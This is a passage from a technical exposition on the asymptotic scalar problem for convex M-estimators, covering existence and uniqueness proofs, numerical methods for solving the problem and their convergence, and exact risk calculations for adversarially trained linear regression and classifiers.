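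For a differentiable loss, the KKT condition at each pair (G, Z) is

ℓ′(v + Z) = μ·( G/√(1 − 1/δ) − v/‖v‖ ).

With α = ‖v‖/√(1 − 1/δ) and κ = ‖v‖/μ, as before, multiplying both sides by κ gives

κℓ′(v + Z) = αG − v.

This is precisely the condition for v + Z to equal the proximal point R = prox_ℓ(αG + Z; κ). It remains to check the two stationary equations for unpenalised M-estimators. Since αG + Z − R = αG − v, equality in the constraint gives

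E[(αG − v)²] = α²/δ and E[G(αG − v)] = α/δ,

and these are the equations. Conversely, any positive solution (α, κ) produces a minimiser v = R − Z, so counting solutions of the equations amounts to counting minimisers and their multipliers.

With a penalty f, a second function w of H and X₀ represents the error in a coefficient. The objective becomes δE[ℓ(v + Z) − ℓ(Z)] + E[f(X₀ + w) − f(X₀)], again under a single convex constraint. At the solution, α = ‖w‖, and the constraint's multiplier gives β, κ and ν.

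This problem also gives the recovery threshold. When v = 0, every residual equals its noise value, so the fit is exact. The KKT conditions hold at v = 0 when some positive multiple of a slope function lies within distance √(1 − 1/δ) of G. Squaring gives D_ℓ ≤ 1 − 1/δ, up to the boundary case. The cone argument gave the same condition.

### Why a minimiser exists and is unique

A convex function on an infinite-dimensional space of this kind reaches its minimum if it is continuous and the set of points where it lies below any given level is bounded. The second condition can fail even for a loss that grows in both directions. For example, with no noise and ℓ(r) = |r|, let v = min(|G|^(−1/2), m). As m grows, E|v| stays bounded while E[v²] goes to infinity, because v is large only on rare draws of G.

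The cone excludes such functions, because an allowed v must be strongly correlated with G. For any t > 0, splitting E[vG] according to whether |G| exceeds t gives

√(1 − 1/δ)·‖v‖ ≤ ‖v‖·√(E[G²; |G| > t]) + t·E|v|,

where the expectation under the root counts only draws with |G| > t. For large t, that root is smaller than √(1 − 1/δ), so ‖v‖ is at most a constant times E|v|. At δ = 2, choosing t = 2 gives ‖v‖ ≤ 10.3·E|v|. An allowed function with a large norm must then be large on a substantial share of draws, and the loss grows at least in proportion to ‖v‖. Bellec and Koriyama also obtain an explicit upper bound on α\* from these constants.

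To prove uniqueness, suppose v₁ and v₂ are both minimisers. By convexity, their midpoint is also a minimiser. If neither v₁ nor v₂ is a multiple of the other, the midpoint's norm is strictly less than the average of their norms, while its correlation with G equals the average of their correlations. The midpoint therefore satisfies the constraint strictly, which is impossible for a minimiser.

The remaining possibility is that v₁ and v₂ lie on the same ray, with v₂ = cv₁ for some c > 1 (or v₁ = 0). The cost is then constant along the segment between them. Each draw's loss is convex along this segment, so for almost every draw it must be a straight line. But with positive probability the residual crosses zero inside the segment, where the loss has its only minimum, so the loss cannot be a straight line. Hence v is unique, and so is α. A further argument shows that μ is unique when v ≠ 0, and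 κ is then unique too.

For single-index models, the problem is to minimise E[ℓ_Y(aQ + v)] over a number a and a function v of G, Q and Y in the same cone. The cost can keep falling along a direction in which no loss increases. The direction most likely to lie in the cone comes from p\*, the function closest to G among those allowed by the signs of the losses. The correlation between p\* and G is √(1 − 1/δ_exist), so this direction lies in the cone exactly when δ ≤ δ_exist. For logistic regression with uninformative features, p\* is at 45° to G, which is the half-angle of the cone at δ = 2. When δ > δ_exist, the cone is too narrow to contain any such direction. Koriyama and Bellec prove that the norms of v then stay bounded, so a minimiser exists.

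### Where the method came from, and other proofs

Montanari and colleagues introduced the function-space method for max-margin classifiers, whose equations describe the separable side of the threshold, and suggested that it would apply widely. Liang and Sur used it for boosting, and Celentano, Montanari and Wei used it for the lasso. Bellec and Koriyama took their approach from these earlier uses.

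Celentano, Cheng and colleagues (2025) derive the same equations from a theory of iterative algorithms in *State evolution beyond first-order methods I*. Each step of their algorithms either makes a gradient-like update or solves a complete min-max problem with the same random matrix. The paper proves that the recursion predicting the iterates has a unique solution at every step. An M-estimator corresponds to a single min-max step, so, as a special case, the four stationary equations have a unique solution.

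Celentano and colleagues make stronger assumptions. They require the functions in each min-max step to be smooth and strongly convex, which rules out least absolute deviations, Huber's loss and the lasso penalty, but the functions do not have to be separable across coordinates. Their proof builds on the earlier ones by applying Montanari and colleagues' recipe one step at a time, without reducing the problem to scalars.

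*An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization* (2026) applies the same method to data that need not be Gaussian. The KKT conditions again give existence, now under an extra condition on the slopes of the loss, and the midpoint argument gives uniqueness.

*Spectral Dependence of Convex Regularization* (2026) proves existence differently, for feature matrices whose distribution is unchanged by rotations of the parameter space. It reduces four equations to two in two positive unknowns and applies the Poincaré–Miranda theorem, a version of the intermediate value theorem for several variables. In two dimensions, if one continuous function on a rectangle has opposite signs on the left and right sides, and another has opposite signs on the bottom and top, then both are zero at some common point. This gives existence without any optimisation problem over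 functions, but the theorem does not limit the number of common zeros, so uniqueness needs a separate argument.

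## How is the scalar problem solved, and do the methods converge?

Least squares and ridge regression have closed-form answers. Most other losses and penalties require computing α numerically, by searching over the variables one at a time, taking gradient steps in all of them at once, or iterating the stationary equations. Each of these methods involves evaluating the expectations in the scalar problem.

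### Evaluating the expectations

Each expectation involves only two independent random variables: G and Z for the loss, and H and X₀ for the penalty. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that one can differentiate the envelope inside the expectation, even when the loss has corners, so the derivatives are expectations too.

Some of these expectations have closed forms. For a zero coefficient in the lasso, with threshold θ = tω, the squared error is

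E[soft(ωH; θ)²] = 2ω²·[(1 + t²)Φ(−t) − tφ(t)],

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. In the earlier lasso example (t = 2, ω ≈ 0.605) this is about 0.004. The same calculation for a coefficient of ±1 gives about 0.80. Weighting the two by 87.2% and 12.8% gives the squared error of 0.106, nearly all of it from the nonzero coefficients.

When the expectation has no closed form, the usual choice is quadrature, which replaces it with a weighted sum over a few points. Gauss–Hermite quadrature is designed for normal variables and works very well on smooth functions, but it is much less accurate on functions with corners. The five-point rule is exact for polynomials up to degree nine, yet it gives 0.67 for E|G|, whose true value is 0.80. Splitting the integral at the corner fixes this. For the logistic loss, a proximal operator with no closed form must also be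 evaluated at every quadrature point. Salehi and colleagues compute it by finding the root of an increasing function of one variable.

One can also average over a large random sample. It helps to draw the sample once and reuse it, because fresh draws at every step would make the objective change randomly between steps. The fixed-sample problem is still convex-concave, since each draw's envelope is convex-concave in the same way as the expected one, but the term αβ²/(2τ_h) then needs the sample average of H² in place of 1.

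### Searching one variable at a time

The two-scalar problem for squared loss maximises over β and minimises over τ. For each trial β, an inner search finds the minimising τ, and an outer search maximises the resulting function of β. When there is noise and β > 0, the objective is strictly convex in τ, so bisection on the sign of the derivative finds the only minimum.

The outer search over β is just as reliable. For fixed τ, the objective is −β²/2 plus a concave function of β, so its slope falls by at least 1 for every unit increase in β. Minimising over τ preserves this property, which Qiu uses to prove that the optimal β is unique. The property also bounds the numerical error. If the outer slope at a trial β is 0.001, then β is within 0.001 of the optimum.

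Twenty bisection steps shrink an interval by a factor of about a million, so two nested searches of 20 steps each need about 400 evaluations. Four nested searches would need 160,000, which is slow if each evaluation involves a two-dimensional integral, so it helps to eliminate variables by hand first. Nested search also handles perfect recovery if α is the outermost variable, because the search then stops at α = 0.

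For the lasso, it is often easier to start from the ratio t = θ/ω than from λ. With t fixed, one solves the single equation for ω and then computes λ = θ(δ − q). Repeating this for a range of t traces the whole curve of error against λ.

### Gradient steps can spiral outwards

Gradient descent-ascent moves the minimised variables down the slope and the maximised variables up it. For F = xy with step size η, the update is

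x ← x − ηy, y ← y + ηx.

The function xy is convex-concave and its only saddle point is the origin, but simultaneous gradient descent-ascent moves away from it. Each step (−ηy, ηx) is perpendicular to the current position (x, y), so by Pythagoras the squared distance from the origin grows by a factor of 1 + η². With η = ½, a start at distance 1 ends up at distance 9.3 after 20 steps. With a smaller η, the distance grows more slowly but still increases at every step.

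Updating x first and using the new value to update y stops the growth, but the points circle the origin forever. With η = ½ and starting point (1, 0), their distance from the origin stays between about 0.89 and 1.16.

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, first takes a trial step. It then returns to the starting point and moves using the gradient from the trial point. On xy this gives

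x ← (1 − η²)x − ηy, y ← (1 − η²)y + ηx,

and the squared distance changes by a factor of 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. With η = ½, the distance after 20 steps is 0.13. The trial step works because it shows where the other variable is heading. Optimistic descent-ascent achieves much the same by reusing the previous gradient for the look-ahead, which saves one gradient evaluation per step.

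Plain descent-ascent can also converge on this problem if some step sizes are negative. In *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, Shugart and Altschuler (2025) alternate between step sizes (h, −h) and (−h, h) for the two variables. On xy, each pair of steps multiplies both x and y by 1 − h². They prove that the method fails even on this problem unless the step sizes vary over time, differ between the variables and are sometimes negative.

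### Guarantees with and without strong convexity

A function is strongly convex-concave if, for some μ > 0, its curvature is at least μ in the minimised variables and at most −μ in the maximised variables. The condition number C is the gradient's largest rate of change divided by μ. The table gives the order of the number of steps needed to reach accuracy ε. The middle column uses the squared gradient as the measure of accuracy, and the last column uses the distance to the saddle point.

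| Method | Convex-concave | Strongly convex-concave |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous descent-ascent | May not converge | C²·log(1/ε) |
| Alternating descent-ascent | May not converge | C^1.5·log(1/ε) |
| Extragradient or optimistic | 1/ε | C·log(1/ε) |
| Alternating, with negative momentum | 1/ε | C·log(1/ε) |

The last row is from *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (Shugart, Wang and Altschuler, 2026). Momentum normally adds a fraction of the previous move to the next one. This method instead subtracts half of the previous move, which damps the rotation. Earlier work had proved convergence only for bilinear, quadratic and strongly convex-concave problems.

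Without strong convexity, the convergence rate also depends on which point one reports. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, measure the extragradient method by how much either side could still gain if the other stayed fixed. This gain shrinks like 1/T for the average of the first T points, but only like 1/√T for the last point. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (2022) proves the same 1/√T rate for a constant step size under convex constraints such as α ≥ 0.

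All these results assume that the gradient changes at a bounded rate. The scalar problem violates this assumption near the edges of its domain because of terms such as αβ²/τ_h. To avoid this, one can restrict the four variables to a box bounded away from zero. If the restricted problem has a saddle point strictly inside the box, that point is also a saddle point of the whole problem, because a local minimum of a convex function is a global one. Malik and Hassibi use a similar restriction in their proof. They also use the fact that if functions converge uniformly on the box to a function with a unique saddle point, their saddle points converge to that point. For the same reason, small errors in the expectations cause only small errors in α when the saddle point is unique.

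### Local rates for least squares

How fast descent-ascent converges near a saddle point depends on the second derivatives there. For least squares with δ = 2 and σ = 1, the scalar cost is

F(α, β) = β(√2·√(α² + 1) − α) − β²/2,

with its saddle point at α = β = 1. The second derivatives are

- in α: √2·β/(α² + 1)^(3/2) = ½
- in β: −1
- mixed: √2·α/√(α² + 1) − 1 = 0.

The mixed derivative makes the iterates rotate when the objective is xy. Here it is zero, so to first order each variable approaches its solution independently. One step multiplies the error in α by 1 − η/2 and the error in β by 1 − η. The best common step size is η = 4/3, which shrinks both errors to a third of their size at every step.

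The extragradient method replaces these factors by 1 − η/2 + η²/4 and 1 − η + η². At its best step size, η = 2/3, both equal 7/9, so the method is several times slower than plain descent-ascent on this problem. Each step also needs two gradient evaluations instead of one, to protect against rotation that this problem does not have.

For other values of δ, the mixed derivative is still zero, but the curvature in α is (δ − 1)²/δ. At δ = 1.1 this is 0.009, so a step of size 1 removes less than 1% of the error in α. A penalty can make convergence much faster. For ridge regression with δ = 2, σ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the two curvatures are 1.38 and −1.10, and the mixed derivative is −0.12. Each step of size 0.8 then eventually reduces the error more than tenfold.

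Different step sizes for the two variables can help too. At δ = 2, step sizes of 2 for α and 1 for β cancel both errors to first order. *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (Li, Farnia and colleagues, 2022) studies the same linear approximation for functions that need not be convex in the minimised variable. For some of these functions, descent-ascent converges only if the ratio of the maximised variable's step to the minimised variable's step exceeds the maximised variable's condition number. For a convex-concave problem with strict curvature, it converges near the saddle point at any ratio if both steps are small enough.

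### Iterating the stationary equations

The stationary equations can be written as t = S(t), where t = (α, β, ν, κ). Fixed-point iteration starts from a guess and applies S repeatedly. It needs no step size and takes only a few lines of code, which is probably why it is popular.

For unpenalised least squares, put κ at its solution, 1/(δ − 1). The remaining equation gives the update

α² ← (α² + σ²)/δ.

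With δ = 2, σ = 1 and a start at zero, α² goes 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, and so on towards 1. In general, each step multiplies the distance to the solution by 1/δ. If one updates all four unknowns at once from their previous values, the same reduction takes two steps.

The iteration is slow when δ is close to 1. At δ = 1.1 the solution is α² = 10, but ten steps from zero reach only 6.1. It is also easy to stop too early, because the remaining error is the size of the last change divided by δ − 1. At δ = 1.1, a last change of 0.01 in α² leaves an error of 0.1.

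For comparison, these are the numbers of steps needed to reduce a small error in α by a factor of 1,000, with κ at its solution for the fixed-point iteration and the best common step size for the gradient methods:

| Method | δ = 2 | δ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection on the slope of the cost in α | 10 | 10 |
| Descent-ascent | 7 | 380 |
| Extragradient | 28 | 771 |
| Fixed-point iteration | 10 | 73 |

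All of these methods run quickly because the problem has so few variables. But with a fixed number of iterations, a risk curve plotted down to δ = 1 will level off where it should diverge.

### Why a unique solution is not enough

The equation for κ in least squares is δκ = 1 + κ. One can turn it into an iteration in two ways:

κ ← (1 + κ)/δ or κ ← δκ − 1.

Both versions have the same unique fixed point. At δ = 2, starting from κ = 0.9, the left-hand version gives 0.95, 0.975, 0.9875 and converges to 1. The right-hand version gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, −0.6 and diverges.

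Even when the solution is unique, an iteration may fail to converge to it, depending on how the equations are rearranged. Near the solution, each step multiplies the error by the derivative of S, which here is 1/δ for one version and δ for the other. With several unknowns, the derivative is a matrix, and all its eigenvalues must be smaller than 1 in absolute value. This condition guarantees convergence only from starting points near the solution.

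A common remedy is damping, which moves only part of the way from t to S(t). It helps when S overshoots. For instance, if the derivative of S is −2, moving a third of the way cancels the error to first order. If the derivative is real and greater than 1, damping slows the divergence but doesn't stop it.

### What has been proved about the iteration

For general losses and penalties, Thrampoulidis and colleagues reported in 2016 that the recursion converged in their experiments, but they left conditions for convergence to future work. The 2019 evidence for logistic regression was also only experimental.

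Han (2022), in *Noisy Linear Inverse Problems under Convex Constraints*, supplied a proof for least squares with the parameters constrained to a closed convex set. Let v(ω) be the mean squared error per parameter when one observes x₀ directly, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation ω in each entry, and projects the result onto the set. The equation to solve is

α² = v(ω), with ω² = (α² + σ²)/δ.

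Han proves that the scalar equation has at most one positive solution α*, and that iterating from α = 0 converges to α* whenever it exists. Eventually each step multiplies the error by at most ρ, for any ρ between α*²/(α*² + σ²) and 1. For unpenalised least squares, this ratio equals 1/δ.

The rate follows from two properties of projections. As the noise grows, v(ω) does not decrease and v(ω)/ω² does not increase. Because v(ω) does not decrease, an iteration starting from zero increases steadily toward the solution without overshooting. Because v(ω)/ω² does not increase, v grows at most in proportion to α² + σ², so its slope in α² at the solution is at most α²/(α² + σ²), which is below 1.

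Constraints therefore speed up the iteration as well as reducing the risk. In the earlier example where all the true parameters are zero and none may be negative, with δ = 2 and σ = 1, the update is α² ← (α² + 1)/4. Starting from α² = 0, it gives 0.25, 0.3125 and 0.328, and converges to ⅓.

Han also gives bounds that are useful for checking a computed answer:

σ²D_∞/(δ − D_∞) ≤ α² ≤ σ²D/(δ − D),

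where the upper bound is the earlier formula for the cone of allowed errors at x₀ (for δ > D), and D_∞ is the corresponding quantity for the constraint set seen from very far away. For a bounded set D_∞ = 0, and a solution exists for every δ > 0.

However, the solution to the scalar problem may not give the risk, even when it is unique and the iteration reliably finds it. Han's theorem about the error also requires that the residuals do not vanish. When the constrained fit can reproduce the data, several near-minimisers may have different errors, and Han constructs an example where the risk has no deterministic limit.

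Work from 2025 and 2026 proves convergence in other special cases. *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent* (2025) treats a system of two equations under a strong convexity assumption. It shows that the system has a unique solution by turning it into the minimisation of a strongly convex function. It also proves that a recursion describing gradient descent converges to this solution at a linear rate if the step size is small enough. This recursion differs from applying S repeatedly.

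*Degree-$o(n)$ optimality of Approximate Message Passing* (2026) proves convergence for a one-variable recursion that tracks an optimally tuned form of AMP. The map is increasing, so the iterates move in one direction and converge to the first fixed point in that direction. If there are several fixed points, the limit depends on the starting point.

Other recent results establish a solution but not a way to reach it. Celentano and colleagues prove that the solution of the four equations is unique, and *Spectral Dependence of Convex Regularization* expressly does not claim convergence from an arbitrary starting point. None of these proofs covers the four-equation recursion for a general loss and penalty. This matters less in practice than it might seem, because one can always solve the convex-concave problem directly with a method that is guaranteed to converge.

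### An iteration that finds the wrong answer

Qiu found that iterating his two equations for naive mean field can lead to the wrong fixed point. He used a spike-and-slab prior, under which each coefficient is exactly zero with probability q and otherwise normal. The error occurred when q was 0.8 or 0.9 and he iterated from his usual starting point. He also warns that the iteration may not converge at all when δ is very small.

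Qiu does not explain the failure. One possible cause is that the penalty was no longer convex, since the equations have only one positive solution when there is noise and the penalty is convex. His simplest sufficient condition for convexity becomes much stricter as q grows. With noise variance 1, it requires the normal part of the prior to have a variance of at most about 0.42 at q = 0.5, 0.12 at q = 0.8 and 0.05 at q = 0.9. But the condition is not necessary, so failing it does not prove that the penalty was non-convex.

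He suggests two remedies. One is to minimise the original high-dimensional objective for a large n and compare the solution's error with the prediction. He did this by gradient descent with n = 8,000. The other is to look for the optimum of the two-variable max-min problem directly, by a grid search or by iterating from several starting points.

### Checking a computed answer

It helps to run the solver from several starting points, including an α close to zero and a very large one. For an increasing one-variable map, such as Han's, iterating from below all the fixed points converges to the smallest, and iterating from above them converges to the largest. If the two limits agree, there is only one fixed point. If α keeps shrinking or growing, it makes sense to compare δ with the thresholds for perfect recovery and for existence before looking for a fault in the solver.

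The next check is to substitute the answer into every stationary equation. The residuals should be close to zero, but near δ = 1 the error can be large even when they are small, for the same reason that it can be large when the last step is small.

The next check uses the objective. At a proposed solution (α̂, β̂), the optimal value of the scalar problem lies between the largest value of F(α̂, β) over β and the smallest value of F(α, β̂) over α. These two values are equal only at a saddle point, so comparing them will catch a stationary point that is not one. The comparison is not very sensitive to errors in α, however. In the least-squares example, α̂ = 1.1 is 10% too large, yet with β̂ = 1 the two values are 0.5024 and 0.5000. Since the gap grows with the square of the error, three correct digits in α require a gap below about one part in a million.

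The last check is to fit the actual model to simulated data of moderate size. For least squares at δ = 2, twenty datasets with p = 500 determine the mean squared error to within about 2%. At δ = 1.1 the uncertainty is closer to 5%, so the same precision requires larger datasets or more of them. Only this check can detect a mistake in the derivation, because a solver will satisfy the wrong equations as accurately as the right ones. Such a mistake could be a missing factor of δ or a formula from a paper that gives A a different variance.

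## What has the method shown about adversarial and other robust training?

Adversarial training replaces each term of the training loss with the largest value it could take if someone slightly altered that observation's features. In experiments with neural networks, it usually makes predictions more accurate on altered inputs and less accurate on ordinary ones. But with very little training data, it can improve predictions on ordinary inputs too. Linear regression behaves similarly, and there the scalar problem gives exact risks.

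### The worst change to an input

Javanmard and colleagues study the linear model with squared loss and Gaussian noise. When the entries of A have variance 1/p, each row aᵢ has length close to 1, and the adversary can move it by up to ε/√p, a small distance compared with that length. But the adversary chooses the direction after seeing the fit x, so it can shift each prediction aᵢᵀx by εb, where b = ‖x‖/√p is the typical size of a fitted coefficient. The predictions have standard deviation b, so an attack with ε = 0.5 can move every prediction by half a standard deviation.

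To derive this, let rᵢ = yᵢ − aᵢᵀx and move aᵢ by a vector d. The residual changes by −dᵀx, which is at most εb in size by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The adversary reaches this maximum by moving along x, in whichever direction makes the residual larger. The worst-case loss is therefore

½(|rᵢ| + εb)² = ½rᵢ² + εb|rᵢ| + ½ε²b².

Eliminating the inner maximisation leaves the sum of a squared loss, an absolute loss whose weight depends on the size of the fit, and a ridge penalty.

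### Five scalars, or four

Every term of this loss contains b, so the loss does not split into a separable loss and a separable penalty. Javanmard and colleagues rewrite it as a maximum over an extra dual vector with one entry per parameter. The vector's best direction has a formula for any fixed length, so only the length remains as a variable. The resulting problem minimises over two scalars, α and τ_g, and maximises over three, β, τ_h and the new length. They prove that the objective is convex in the first two and concave in the other three.

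Their theorem states that all five are unique if ε > 0, or if ε = 0 and δ > 1. But the proof establishes uniqueness only for α, and the error on altered inputs also depends on b.

Another choice of scalars closes the gap. As for classifiers, split the fit into m·x₀ and an orthogonal part of length s√p, and let γ² be the mean square of the true coefficients. Then b² = m²γ² + s², and the problem becomes

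min over m, s ≥ 0, τ > 0, max over β ≥ 0 of { βτ/2 − βs + δ·E[e(ωG; τ/β)] }, with ω² = σ² + (m − 1)²γ² + s².

Here e is the Moreau envelope of ½(|r| + εb)². Its expectation increases with ω, and ω is strictly convex in (m, s) whenever there is noise, so for β > 0 the cost is strictly convex in m and s. For ε > 0, β cannot be zero at a saddle point, because the best fit would then be x = 0, whose residuals are far from zero, and raising β would increase the cost. So m and s are unique, and so are α and b.

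The proximal operator of this loss is soft thresholding followed by shrinkage. With κ = τ/β, a training residual behaves like soft(ωG; κεb)/(1 + κ), so the fit passes exactly through a positive fraction of the observations. At δ = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, that fraction is about 87%.

### Reading off both risks

The standard risk is the expected squared error on an unaltered new observation, σ² + α² = ω². For the adversarial risk, someone attacks the new observation with strength ε_test, which may differ from the ε used in training. The residual before the attack is normal with variance ω², so the adversarial risk is

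E[(|ωG| + ε_test·b)²] = ω² + ε_test²b² + 2√(2/π)·ε_test·bω.

For γ = σ = 1 and ε_test = 0.5, solving the scalar problem gives the following standard and adversarial risks, in that order:

| Training ε | δ = 0.5 | δ = 2 | δ = 10 | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 2.50, 4.42 | 2.00, 4.10 | 1.11, 2.28 | 1.00, 2.05 |
| 0.25 | 2.50, 4.42 | 1.53, 2.87 | 1.12, 1.98 | 1.05, 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 2.40, 4.20 | 1.42, 2.31 | 1.25, 1.84 | 1.23, 1.76 |
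| 1 | 1.90, 2.92 | 1.70, 1.97 | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |

Javanmard and colleagues checked their predicted curves against gradient descent results. They used p = 1,000 for the trade-off between the two risks, and averaged over 100 random datasets for the curves of standard risk. The predictions were close in both cases.

### When it helps on ordinary inputs

At δ = 0.5 and δ = 2, adversarial training lowers the standard risk, which is measured on unattacked test inputs. At δ = 10, it raises that risk for all but the smallest ε. Adversarial training acts here as ordinary regularisation: it shrinks the fit, which reduces variance but adds bias, and when data is plentiful, as at δ = 10, there is little variance to remove. At δ = 2, its risk of 1.42 is barely above the 1.414 of ridge regression with the best penalty.

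For small ε and δ > 1, Javanmard and colleagues find that the standard risk is approximately

δσ²/(δ − 1) − 2√(2/π)·σ³δ^(3/2)·ε / ((δ − 1)²·√(σ² + γ²(δ − 1))).

The four-scalar problem gives the same slope. The slope is negative at every δ, so training with a weak enough attack always helps a little, however much data there is. With γ = σ = 1, the slope is about −3.2 at δ = 2 but only about −0.2 at δ = 10, where the calculated turning point is about ε = 0.15.

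Below δ = 1, the curve is almost flat for small ε. As ε → 0, the fit approaches the shortest coefficient vector that reproduces the data, the same one ridge regression selects. At δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the fit still passes through more than 99% of the observations, and the risk has hardly changed.

At the other extreme, a strong enough attack makes x = 0 the best fit. For γ = σ = 1, this happens once ε exceeds about 0.89·√(1 + 2/δ), or 0.97 at δ = 10, which follows from comparing the slopes of the loss at x = 0. Both risks in the last row therefore equal the variance of y, 2.00, at δ = 10 and with unlimited data.

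### When it helps against the attack

At δ = 2, training against the attack one will face does not give the lowest adversarial risk. Training at that attack's strength, ε = 0.5, gives a risk of 2.31, which is worse than always predicting zero, while training against an attack twice as strong gives 1.97. The training loss measures the attack's effect on residuals that the fit has already made too small, so it understates the damage on new data. With limited data, it is better to tune ε than to set it to the adversary's strength.

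With unlimited data this problem disappears. The estimate is then m·x₀ for some m between 0 and 1, and so is every fit on the best possible trade-off curve, meaning that no linear predictor has both risks lower. For ε_test = 0.5 the curve runs from m = 1, with risks 1.00 and 2.05, to m ≈ 0.52, with risks 1.23 and 1.76. As the training ε rises from 0 to ε_test, m moves continuously from one end to the other, so adversarial training reaches every point on the curve. Javanmard and colleagues prove this as a theorem. (The explicit formula for ε in their proof looks wrong, since it does not return ε = ε_test for the fit with the lowest adversarial risk, but the conclusion does not depend on it.)

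### The double-descent peak moves

As a model gains parameters, its test error often rises to a peak near the point where the model can fit the training data exactly, then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. For least squares the peak is at δ = 1, where the risk is infinite. Javanmard and colleagues show that adversarial training keeps the peak but moves it towards more parameters per observation as ε grows. At ε = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, the risk at δ = 1 is only 1.88, and the peak is about 2.5, near δ = 0.6.

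These results assume independent Gaussian features, a correct linear model and an adversary limited by Euclidean distance. In that setting the attack has no special direction to exploit, and adversarial training differs little from a well-chosen penalty. A neural network might lose accuracy for different reasons, for instance because the attack rules out features that are informative but easy to alter. We cannot tell from the theory how much of the observed trade-off comes from each cause.

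### Classifiers under attack

For classification, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, use two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ. Let V = ‖μ‖ and let each feature have variance 1 around its mean (rescaling the features makes no difference to a linear classifier if one rescales the attack too). The losses they consider are decreasing, so the worst attack simply lowers the score of the correct label:

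ℓ(yᵢaᵢᵀx − ε‖x‖\*),

where ‖x‖\* is the largest change in score that an attack of size 1 can cause. If the adversary has a budget of Euclidean distance, this is the length of x. If every feature can move by up to ε (an ℓ∞ attack), it is Σⱼ|xⱼ|. If only the total movement over all features is limited (an ℓ1 attack), it is the largest |xⱼ|.

The training loss has no minimiser when some classifier gets every training observation right even after the attack. For a Euclidean attack of size ε = ε₀V, this happens with high probability when δ is below

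δ\* = max over c of (1 − c²) / E[((ε₀ − c)V + G)₊²],

where c is the cosine of the angle between x and μ. With V = 1, the threshold is about 3.70 without an attack, 1.51 at ε₀ = 0.5 and 0.72 at ε₀ = 1. A stronger adversary makes the data harder to separate, so more parameters are necessary.

The scalar problem grows to seven variables below the threshold and six above it. In both cases the theorems prove uniqueness for just three of the minimised variables, which determine the component of the fit along μ, its length and ‖x‖\*. Fortunately, the accuracies depend on nothing else:

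- standard accuracy: Φ(μᵀx/‖x‖)
- robust accuracy: Φ((μᵀx − ε‖x‖\*)/‖x‖)

For Euclidean attacks these are Φ(cV) and Φ((c − ε₀)V), and the scalar problem above the threshold shrinks to three variables.

Below the threshold, gradient descent converges in direction to a maximum-margin classifier. A Euclidean attack subtracts ε from the margin of every direction, so the direction with the largest margin stays the same and training against the attack does not change the predicted labels. ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks penalise some directions more than others, and in the separable regime training against them lowers standard accuracy.

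Above the threshold, increasing the size of the Euclidean attack used in training raises the standard accuracy until the fit collapses to zero. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi treat this as a surprise, but it has a fairly simple explanation. Near the collapse, the fit points along Σᵢ yᵢaᵢ, as it does under a very heavy penalty. For two round Gaussian clusters, this is the best direction available without prior knowledge of the direction of μ. With V = 1 and δ just above 3.70, the standard accuracy rises from about 73% under ordinary training to about 81% near the collapse. This gain is little evidence of robustness, because the collapse comes at ε = √(V² + 1/δ) ≈ 1.13, and an attack of that size leaves a robust accuracy of only 41%.

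Under ℓ∞ attacks above the threshold, standard accuracy first rises with ε and then falls, and the turning point depends on δ. Simulations with 400 features and 100 trials per point follow these curves closely. Under both Euclidean and ℓ∞ attacks, standard accuracy only fell as the number of features per observation grew, so there was no double descent.

In this model, the best linear direction is the difference of the class means, which is unusually easy to find, so anything that pushes the fit towards it looks better than it usually would. The paper also has theorems for correlated features, where this direction is no longer the best.

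### Matching the penalty to the attack

The quantity ‖x‖\* can also guide the choice of penalty. With p = 1,000, a coefficient vector with one nonzero entry and another with 1,000 equal entries can both have Euclidean length 1. A Euclidean attack can then shift their scores by the same amount, but an ℓ∞ attack can shift the second score about 32 times as far as the first, because Σⱼ|xⱼ| is √1000 times larger. Penalising Σⱼ|xⱼ| therefore seems sensible against ℓ∞ attacks, even when the true coefficients are not sparse.

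Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, work out when this is right. In their model, the features are isotropic Gaussian and the labels depend on one linear score of them, possibly with noise. They add the penalty λΣⱼ|xⱼ|^r to the adversarial loss. They derive eight equations in eight unknowns from a version of Gordon's theorem and state that the solution is unique. Three of the unknowns determine the errors: the fit's overlap with the truth, its length, and its size in the norm that matters for the attack.

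They divide the robust error into the standard error and a boundary error, which is the chance that the classifier is right before the attack and wrong after it. They compare the penalties r = 1, 2 and 3 under an ℓ∞ attack of scaled size ε = 0.2, using the best λ for each. When data are scarce, r = 1 has the lowest robust error. The advantage comes from the boundary error, which vanishes as δ → 0 only for r = 1. Over a grid of δ and ε, r = 1 beats r = 2 mostly where δ is small and ε is large.

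At δ = 1, the best r is near 2 for very weak attacks and falls smoothly to 1 as they get stronger, so for attacks of intermediate strength the best penalty is neither the lasso's nor ridge's. One would not have guessed this from general error bounds. Vilucchio and colleagues also prove such a bound, without assuming Gaussian data. It contains a term proportional to ε times the largest value of ‖x‖\* that the penalty allows, which explains why the matching penalty should eventually do best as attacks get stronger, but not where the change happens.

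The analysis also covers attacks that can move some combinations of features further than others, with attack size measured by √(dᵀΣd) for a positive definite matrix Σ. The matching penalty is xᵀΣ⁻¹x, and it gives the lowest robust error in the experiments, by a margin that grows with ε. Simulations with 1,000 features and 10 random seeds agree with the predicted curves.

The comparison tests every penalty under favorable conditions, because it uses the best λ for each one and assumes the designer knows the shape and strength of the attack. If the actual attack has a different shape, the penalty matched to the assumed shape may be the wrong one. The results also don't cover nonlinear models, which Vilucchio and colleagues leave to future work.

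### Guarding against every nearby distribution

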